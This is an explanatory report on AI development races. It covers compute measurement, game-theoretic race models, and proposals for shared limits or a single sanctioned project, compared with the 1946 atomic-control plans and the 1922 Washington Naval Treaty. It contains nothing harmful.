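# Preventing an AI race: a single development project or shared limits on building AI

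## Why AI developers race, and two proposed ways to stop them

An AI race is a competition to build more capable artificial intelligence in which each developer gains by moving faster and spending less on safety than is good for everyone. The main competitors are a few companies, most of them American, but the governments of the United States and China also have a stake in who gets ahead.

Safety here means the work that keeps a powerful system from doing great harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes some of this work: training a model carefully, looking inside it to see what it is doing, and holding it back when something looks wrong. All of this takes time, which a developer could instead use to build a more capable model.

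People who fear the race have proposed two ways to stop it. In the first, many developers obey the same limits on the size of the AI systems they build. In the second, only a single project may build systems larger than a certain limit. Both require a way to measure the size of an AI system, so this report covers measurement first.

### Training runs and their size

In a training run, a developer feeds a model a large amount of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The compute of a training run is the total number of operations, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes ten million billion billion operations.

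Stocks of AI chips are usually measured in H100-equivalents, because chips differ in speed. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format that developers often use for training. At that peak rate, 100,000 H100s would finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days. Real runs take longer because chips operate well below their peak rate.

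Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, estimates that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the most of any model on Epoch's public record. Its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is about 2 × 10²⁵, so the record grew some 25-fold in a little over two years. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. These figures are uncertain because companies seldom publish their training compute. For example, Epoch marks its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative, with a likely range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶.

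After one model sets a record for training compute, many others soon reach the same level. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and by June 2025 Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed more than 30. A training run of that size costs tens of millions of dollars. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A limit set at a fixed number of FLOP therefore applies to few developers in its first year and many more a few years later.

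Building the most advanced models is still expensive enough to keep the field small. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of a cutting-edge model in the billions of dollars, counts five companies that have been able to spend that much, and judges the race between OpenAI and Anthropic to be the most important. Some leading developers rent most of their chip capacity from cloud companies, which is why Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates chip use and ownership separately.

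A model's capability also depends on more than compute. Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress, so a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today can outperform an older model trained with more.

### A race between companies and a race between countries

AI companies in one country compete for customers, revenue and staff, and their government could bind them all by law. No government has that power over both the United States and China, which compete for economic and military position. Much confusion in the debate comes from treating these as one race, since a measure that ends the race between companies may have no effect on the race between countries, or may intensify it.

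In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the gap between American AI companies seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six to twelve months. He was explaining why a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model was a substantial concession, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. He has an interest in making the delay look substantial, but independent estimates of the gap with China are close to his. Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to that, because Epoch dates models by public release and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months.

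The two races are connected. ChinaTalk reports that the top American labs have about sixteen times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers make up around half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If this is right, China's speed depends partly on America's, and an American slowdown would shrink the lead less than people usually suppose.

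Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) also links the pressure to race to the size of the American lead in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as able as people across most kinds of work). The larger the lead, the less reason the United States has to hurry, so a measure that speeds up American work might later allow more caution. It might equally prompt China to speed up, leaving the lead unchanged.

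Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because countries are racing and he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants companies and democratic governments to set a slower pace at home while the United States seeks coordination with China. He also thinks competition can improve companies' practices. When job candidates tell rival companies that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he says, the rivals adopt it. Forethought also considers such a "race to the top" possible, but leaves open whether it outweighs the race to the bottom.

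Developers fear that an early lead in AI, even of a few months, could grow by itself. Such a lead would matter little if they were competing for ordinary market share. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and its researchers attributed much of this to help from AI. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human involvement. A developer that believes the first to reach that point will keep its lead permanently will see almost no value in coming second.

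### A game with two developers

A small game, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how that belief produces a race. Two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. Winning is worth 100 points and losing is worth 0. A disaster takes 100 points from each developer, whoever caused it. The chance of disaster is 5% if the winner was careful and 20% if the winner was fast. The developers are equally likely to win if they make the same choice, but if only one is fast, that one always wins.

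Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is a 95% chance of no disaster, so each expects 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 100 = 42.5. If only A is fast, A expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, while B has no chance of winning but still bears the 20% risk of disaster, so B expects −20. If both are fast, each expects 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
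|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 42.5, 42.5 | −20, 60 |
| **A is fast** | 60, −20 | 20, 20 |

If B is careful, A gets 60 by going fast and 42.5 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 20 by going fast and −20 by being careful. A does better by going fast either way, and so does B. Both therefore go fast and get 20 each, with a 20% chance of disaster, though both would prefer the 42.5 and 5% chance of disaster they would get if both were careful. This can happen even if neither developer is reckless or mistaken. Promises do not help, because each developer does better by breaking its promise whatever the other does.

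This result depends on the assumed 20% risk from a fast winner. If that risk is p, going fast against a careful rival is worth 100 − 200p, which falls below the 42.5 from mutual care once p exceeds 28.75%. Above that point, two careful developers have no reason to defect, provided each trusts the other to stay careful. But a developer facing a fast rival should still go fast at any p below 100%, because being careful and losing does not lower the risk. Mutual restraint and racing are therefore both stable when p is between 28.75% and 100%, whereas at lower risk each developer does better by going fast whatever its rival does.

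The value of losing matters just as much. If losing is worth −50, as it might be to a government that feared subordination to a rival power, two careful developers expect only 18.75 each. A lone fast developer still gets 60, and the danger needed to keep both developers careful rises from 28.75% to about 41%. This is one reason to expect a race between countries to be harder to stop than one between companies.

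### "Racing to the Precipice"

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then succeeds with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

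A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 in a disaster. The number e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, dropping precautions is the main way to get ahead.

In a Nash equilibrium, no team gains by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But its AI is also less safe by ε in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when seε/μ = ε/n, which gives s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster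 is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en.

When every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and the risk depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ. At s = Δ/e, doing so is worth no more to the runner-up than letting the leader win, so it gives up. The leader has no need to cut its safety below Δ/e, so it takes more risk when its lead is smaller.

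In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weak teams are the ones that cut precautions. The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ = 2, meaning that the spread in capability is twice the most a team can gain by abandoning all precautions.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
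| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk when teams know nothing about anyone's strength and when they know everyone's. When each team knows only its own strength and μ is large, adding teams lowers the risk. At μ = 10 and enmity e = 1, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and about 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and five teams are less likely than two to be all weak. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own strength, since a team that learns it is weak or has a close rival has a reason to cut corners.

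Based on this, Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between groups, merging teams to reduce their number, and making agreements that let teams move away from the equilibrium together.

The model has serious limits, several of which the paper acknowledges. Each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to what others do. The winner takes everything, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The finding about information depends most on the assumption that teams choose only once, and later work has overturned that finding for races in which developers can respond to each other.

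### What later models change

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which no one checks whether teams are safe. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds a chance of discovery, in a race over many rounds. In each round, the teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and others may discover that a team is unsafe and refuse its products. As a rough example, if one of two teams is unsafe and twice as fast as the other, it takes two thirds of the market instead of the half it would have earned by being careful. A 25% chance of discovery in each round cancels that advantage, ignoring any prize for winning the race.

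Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, went further in two 2026 papers. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose a speed of development at every moment, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits may strike at any time, and the chance of it striking at any given moment does not fall as capability moves further above the threshold.

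A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If two firms race side by side, their profits grow at α − β, but if both keep pace with the safety threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β). Pacing is therefore better for the pair than racing when the hazard, suitably averaged over the race, is at least the growth they give up, (1 − g)(α − β). If α − β is 0.2 a year and g is one half, a hazard of 0.1 a year is enough.

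Even when both firms would gain from pacing, they may not do it. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. In a middle range, either can be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the hazard is high, pacing can last but full-speed racing cannot. In the two-developer table above, by contrast, a developer should never be careful against a fast rival. The results differ because firms here can respond to each other. A firm can pause on its own and still benefit, since the firm left in front has its own reason to avoid a disaster. Faster safety research widens the range in which pacing holds, but racing is still an equilibrium in some range even when safety research moves almost as fast as development.

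Here, information about rivals makes restraint easier to sustain, the opposite of the 2013 result. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deployment. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. The two results are compatible because a team that learns a rival's strength before a single irrevocable choice has a reason to gamble, while a firm that watches its rival over time can make its own restraint depend on what the rival does. Real developers are much closer to the second situation. But racing tends to make rivals harder to observe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that it is likely to promote secrecy and to make cooperation on safety research between the United States and China much harder.

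Their other paper begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is permanent. If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, there is a point past which the firms don't develop the technology in any equilibrium, and the argument extends to more than two firms. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

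Firms' trust in each other matters separately from their ability to monitor each other. Suppose each firm suspects its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are sensible. With moderate trust, stopping at once and never stopping are both equilibria. Better monitoring can do harm in that middle range, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for that. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes faster still. A partly built inspection system may therefore be worse than the designers of a treaty would expect.

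*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between countries. Each government either pauses completely or races at a 15% risk of catastrophe. The value of coming first is a separate quantity, so the model can represent both a friendly contest and one in which the loser becomes a subordinate. The paper concludes that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. How convincing this is depends mostly on how large the danger is and how bad it is to come second, the same two quantities that affected the outcome of the illustrative game.

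Some evidence suggests that people do not weigh the danger as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and better paid but carried a risk that built up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The data did not support the expected difference between the groups or an effect of participants' own attitudes to risk. The opponent's choices and the fear of falling behind mattered more. In this experiment, the risk fell on the person who took it, and the participants were laboratory volunteers, not company boards. Still, the result counts against the hope that frightening enough evidence would slow a race without any agreement.

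### Shared limits, a single project, and four questions

*Racing to the Precipice* offers early versions of both remedies, advising developers to agree on safer conduct and to merge.

Shared limits bind many developers to the same rule. The rule may be a compute cap, which bans training runs that use more than a stated number of FLOP, or a capability threshold, a measured level of ability beyond which a developer must stop or first meet stated conditions. Several AI companies proposed capability thresholds in 2026. Developers still compete below the limit, but the aim is to remove the advantage a developer gains by going faster than the others.

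The alternative is a development monopoly, in which one sanctioned project has permission to develop AI beyond the limit that binds everyone else. The aim is to leave only one competitor in the race. One government might run the project, or many might run it jointly. Because someone must still enforce the limit on everyone else, a monopoly has most of the problems of shared limits, plus the problem of governing the project itself.

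Both ideas predate AI. The great naval powers capped their warships by treaty in 1922, and in 1946 the United States proposed an international monopoly on atomic energy. Four questions are useful for comparing such cases with the plans for AI.

A rule limiting AI development may not cover every developer in the race. A rule for American companies can slow the race between them without restricting China. A rule for today's largest developers may miss future ones, and there may be many. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

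Verification is how parties check that others keep to an agreement. Chips and data centres are physical, so an inspector might count them, but a new training method may be known only to a few people. In the models above, detecting a breach quickly matters as much as detecting it accurately, because once the cheat has an unbeatable lead, the others have no way to respond.

Either approach could leave some competition in place. Under a compute cap, developers can still compete through algorithmic progress, which makes training with the same number of FLOP more dangerous each year. A single project ends competition between companies, but Forethought points out that teams inside it may race each other and that a rival country may respond by starting its own.

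Both proposals would also affect who holds power. Power is concentrated when a few people or groups control abilities or decisions that others can no longer check. Forethought expects a single Western project to hold far more power than any one of several competing projects, with fewer outsiders expert enough to expose abuses. For that reason, it tentatively judges that centralising would do more harm than good. Shared limits would give power to whoever sets them and inspects for breaches. Critics of the 2026 proposals to slow AI development, whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies.

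## The 1946 plan for an international monopoly on atomic energy

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government proposed giving one international body control of the dangerous parts of atomic energy. The plan was an early proposal for a development monopoly, because the body would have done the dangerous work itself instead of only checking on others. Governments never agreed to it. Soviet diplomats suspected that the plan would protect the country in the lead, much as critics now suspect that limits on AI would protect the leading companies.

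The plan began with a committee that the US Secretary of State set up in January 1946 under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee recruited five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity producer. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the other three were senior businessmen. The consultants worked for seven weeks, and in March *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explained their scheme. Historians usually call the document the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

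The consultants assumed the American lead would not last and expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. Competent scientists everywhere knew most of the physics, and other countries had overwhelming reasons to build their own bombs.

### Why inspection was not enough

The consultants unanimously rejected the idea they had started from, which was also the remedy most people had in mind: a treaty that would outlaw atomic bombs, leave each nation free to develop atomic power, and rely on inspectors to catch cheats.

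Peaceful and military work on atomic energy share most of their steps. A bomb needs either plutonium, which a reactor makes from uranium, or uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that enrichment plants separate from the common form. Power reactors can use the same materials. A government with its own reactors or enrichment plants can therefore already do most of what making a bomb requires, and inspectors would have to determine how it intended to use them.

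Inspection would take an enormous effort. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single enrichment plant. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, keep track of scientists and probably students, and question officials of any rank, all as foreigners with special privileges. Few talented scientists would want the job. Inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they were inspecting, and might not recognise a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

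Rivalry worried the consultants even more. As long as nations owned plants they could switch to making bombs, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to cheat too. Inspection might even make this worse, since every visit would imply doubt about the host's good faith. Promises fail here for the same reason as in the small game with two developers. The consultants still thought inspection was vital, but they wanted an arrangement that gave inspectors much less to check and nations much less reason to cheat.

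### One owner for the dangerous work

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. Only the Authority would be allowed to do work that solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. Nations and companies could do other atomic work, under licence where necessary.

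| Only the Authority | Nations and companies |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science |
| Enriching uranium | Running small research reactors on denatured fuel |
| Running reactors that make plutonium and plants that extract it | Running power reactors on denatured fuel, with some supervision |
| Research on atomic explosives | All other atomic research |

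Denatured fuel is uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with material that makes it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants thought that removing this material would take a large installation and considerable skill. A government that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs. The consultants estimated that about half of all atomic power would come from the Authority's own reactors and the rest from national or private ones.

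Under this arrangement, a breach would be much easier to recognise. Only the Authority could mine uranium, so any other mine would be a breach, whatever its owner intended. If nations could mine uranium for peaceful use, an inspector would have to show that a particular mine was supplying a bomb programme. The consultants compared such a breach to a red light. They also thought the whole effort from mine to bomb was too large to hide.

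The plan depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is useful for bombs only in combination with uranium, and rich deposits of both occur only in special geological conditions. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

Under the plan, the Authority would also lead the world in atomic research, including research on explosives, so that nobody could surprise it with a new method. Its scientists would inspect national laboratories while working with them and giving technical advice. If the Authority suspected a secret site, it could present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the government concerned to let inspectors in.

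An international body with its own mines and bomb research would hold a great deal of power, and the consultants had two main answers to this. Some organ of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. Its guards could not stop a government from seizing the plants on its territory, but other governments would have similar plants on theirs and need not be at a disadvantage. The last safeguard was therefore that any new race would start from roughly equal positions, with early warning.

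The consultants left the timetable to negotiators. The Authority would take control of raw materials first and of bomb-making much later, and the United States could keep making bombs in the meantime. If the scheme failed partway through, the United States would still have its plants and knowledge. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures of secret information might shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

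### Baruch's changes and the Soviet counter-proposal

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch kept the Authority and the division between dangerous and safe work. He was less definite about who would own the mines, and he warned that the public had overrated denaturing as a safeguard.

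Baruch's main addition was that the treaty should fix penalties in advance for building or possessing a bomb, holding bomb material illegally, seizing the Authority's plants, obstructing its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. No country would be able to veto these penalties, whereas under the United Nations Charter any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could block such action. Baruch argued that there would be no time for long debate, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

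He also set the order of steps, which the consultants had left open. The control system and its penalties had to be working before the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a very different proposal, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Every country would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, destroy its existing stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violators. There would be no international owner, and the veto would stay. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports that the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied that such bans had a poor record, since thirty countries had signed a 1925 ban on using gas and bacteria in war, yet all the major states had kept large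 stocks.

Each proposed order of steps would have left one side vulnerable. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to international surveyors and give up its own route to a bomb while the United States still had a stockpile. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before there was a working system to show whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The United States offered to move in stages, but it would make each reduction only after another part of the control system was in place.

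On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report that contained the main American principles, including the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported the vote for the *New York Herald Tribune* as a triumph for the American plan. He also noted that Gromyko now accepted majority decisions in everyday inspection work. Gromyko would not accept them for punishment, and the report went next to the Security Council, where he could still use the Soviet veto.

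The positions hardly moved over the next two years. *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (Papers Past) reports that in March 1947 Gromyko insisted that countries destroy their bombs before signing any treaty, and said that unlimited international control would mean unlimited interference in a nation's affairs. By June 1948 he accepted inspection of atomic plants in addition to a ban, but the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) records him still describing the Authority as "a sort of international trust" under American control. In November 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, according to a US government chronology held by ICAAD, but the vote did not bind the Soviet Union. On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off its first atomic explosion.

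A milder American plan might have failed too. The documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Keeping the veto would have removed one Soviet objection, but not the objections to foreign control of industry and to the order of the plan's steps. The Soviet Union was also close to having its own bomb, so it had little reason to accept a deal that left the United States ahead for years.

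### Inspected national programmes instead

Governments eventually chose an arrangement much like the one the consultants had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful atomic energy and inspects it, was founded in 1957, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came into force in 1970. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* notes that cooperation became possible only after a series of incidents and near-misses.

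The treaty lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, though they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire such weapons and must let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In exchange, they may run their own reactors and even enrichment plants. If inspectors find a breach, the agency can report it to the Security Council, where the same five countries hold the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. Members can also leave with three months' notice. Despite these weaknesses, a draft treaty that would cap training compute worldwide models its statement of purpose on this one.

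Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975. By the end of 1975, six had tested a nuclear device, and Israel had probably built weapons without a test. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and nine still have them.

| Position under the treaty | Countries that built nuclear weapons |
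|---|---|
| May keep their weapons | United States, Russia, Britain, France, China |
| Never joined | India, Pakistan, Israel |
| Joined, then left and tested | North Korea |
| Dismantled its weapons, then joined | South Africa |

More than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons and gave them up in the 1990s.

The consultants thought there was no hope of safeguarding the future if nations carried out the dangerous activities themselves. They were largely right about the two main rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, which had more than 60,000 warheads between them by the mid-1980s. India also fits their prediction, since it made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) describes Baruch's warning of a world enslaved by fear as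 "all too accurate", which is a fair judgement for the superpowers.

The consultants were too pessimistic about everyone else. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all enrich uranium under inspection in national or commercial plants that the plan would have forbidden, and none of them has built a bomb. Inspection was only part of the reason. West Germany and Japan had American protection, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon work on weapons, and many countries never wanted a bomb. Inspection seems to have worked best where the motive to cheat was already weak.

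Iraq had a strong motive, and inspection failed there. It belonged to the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research site at Tuwaitha to check the material and buildings it had declared. But Iraq was secretly developing several ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same site. One method used large electromagnets. The United States had used it during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few outsiders were looking for it. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under inspection, hoping to finish before inspectors could respond. The Gulf War of 1991 stopped this work, and inspectors uncovered the wider programme afterwards.

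The consultants had foreseen much of this, including the difficulty inspectors would have with unfamiliar factories. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an additional agreement that gives its inspectors more information and access beyond declared sites, but countries can choose whether to accept it. Even when a breach is found, governments must still decide how to respond. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and in 2025 Israel and the United States struck Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.

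### How far the comparison with AI holds

People on all sides of the AI debate use this history. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, often cites the IAEA as a model, and Amodei has compared the most powerful AI models to nuclear material that someone could turn into weapons. Both examples come from a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which also appeared in Russian in Minval Politika. The essay argues against the comparison because inspectors can account for nuclear material far more easily than for the ingredients of AI, and because the comparison exaggerates how well nuclear control has worked.

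Enriched uranium is a physical substance, but a finished AI model is software that people can copy and send anywhere. Supporters of limits on AI reply that they would control the chips used to train the model, much as the 1946 plan would have controlled uranium. The plan did not rely on secrecy either. The consultants expected that once it was in full operation, no secrets about atomic energy would remain and control would depend on materials and plants. Controlling chips is a good answer for large training runs, but a weaker one once a dangerous model exists, because running a copy takes far less compute than training it.

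Algorithmic progress is a harder problem for the comparison. It keeps reducing the compute needed to reach a given AI capability, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not keep falling in the same way. The consultants relied on what they called firm anchor points in physics, and a compute cap has none. Each improvement in methods brings AI a little closer to the consultants' hypothetical case in which atomic energy could be made from clay.

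AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the strategic value of AI increases by degrees. A treaty therefore cannot just divide countries into those with AI and those without. But nuclear rules also draw lines on continuous scales. For example, the IAEA counts uranium as highly enriched at 20% uranium-235. The consultants expected their own line between safe and dangerous work to move, and wanted the Authority to keep revising it. A limit on AI would need similar revision, probably much more often.

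Governments built the first atomic bombs, whereas private companies lead in AI and sell it across the economy. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, concludes that it is too late for governments to monopolise the technology. This is a convincing objection to a monopoly on all AI. A monopoly only on AI above a very high limit would be closer to the 1946 plan, which left radioactive tracers, research reactors and many power stations to others. It would affect only a handful of companies at first, but they would lose a far more valuable business than uranium miners stood to lose in 1946, so they would have more reason to resist.

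The *Foreign Affairs* essay adds that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. But Hiroshima did not produce an agreement. When the Commission voted 16 months after the bombing, the United States and the Soviet Union were no closer to a deal. The politics may be the most useful part of the comparison. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in an American advantage, and Homeland Security News Wire likens this to China's recent response to calls for an AI slowdown. The delay is just as relevant. The IAEA began 11 years after the plan, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force after 24 years, by which time five countries had the bomb.

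In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) thinks the nuclear comparison is helpful on one point, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and she observes that the heads of leading AI companies also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. The harm from AI would usually come later and less directly, through people who misuse a model after its release, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a release to the general public. Gibbons also wants closer scrutiny of the Manhattan Project framing, which has prompted official calls for a programme like the wartime effort to build the bomb, this time to win the AI race. She wants the US government to have time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

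## The naval treaties that capped warships, 1922 to 1936

In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the warships they were racing to build. All five kept their navies and went on building warships, so the treaty is an example of shared limits among competitors. It largely stopped the race in battleships until the end of 1936, but the race continued in smaller ships, and the treaty system ended after Japan withdrew.

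The three largest navies came out of the First World War with building plans that pointed to a new race. At the start of 1919 Britain had 42 battleships and battlecruisers in service, the United States 16 and Japan 14. If each had finished the ships it had already authorised, the totals by 1923–24 would have been 43, 35 and 22, and the American ships would have been newer and more heavily armed than the British. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation*, an Oxford thesis (Hall, 1982), gives these figures and also shows how much governments wanted to avoid the cost. Britain cut its naval budget from £334 million in 1918–19 to £84 million two years later, and in 1921 the US Navy took 13% of federal spending.

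When the Washington conference opened in November 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the other delegations by listing the ships that each country should scrap. The United States would scrap 30 ships totalling 846,000 tons, half of them still under construction, and Britain would scrap 23. Unlike Baruch, Hughes offered to give up American weapons at the same time as the others gave up theirs, although his country was the best placed to win a race.

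### What the Washington Treaty limited

The treaty text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), sets a total tonnage for each country in two classes of ship, capital ships and aircraft carriers. A capital ship was any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that weighed more than 10,000 tons or had guns of more than 8-inch calibre. In practice this meant battleships and battlecruisers.

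| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The American, British and Japanese totals were in the ratio 5:5:3. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or have guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty also imposed a building holiday, under which nobody could start a new capital ship until November 1931, apart from a few listed exceptions. To prevent evasion, the treaty barred the five governments from building oversized warships for other countries, giving or selling warships to foreign navies, or preparing merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, beyond strengthening their decks for small guns.

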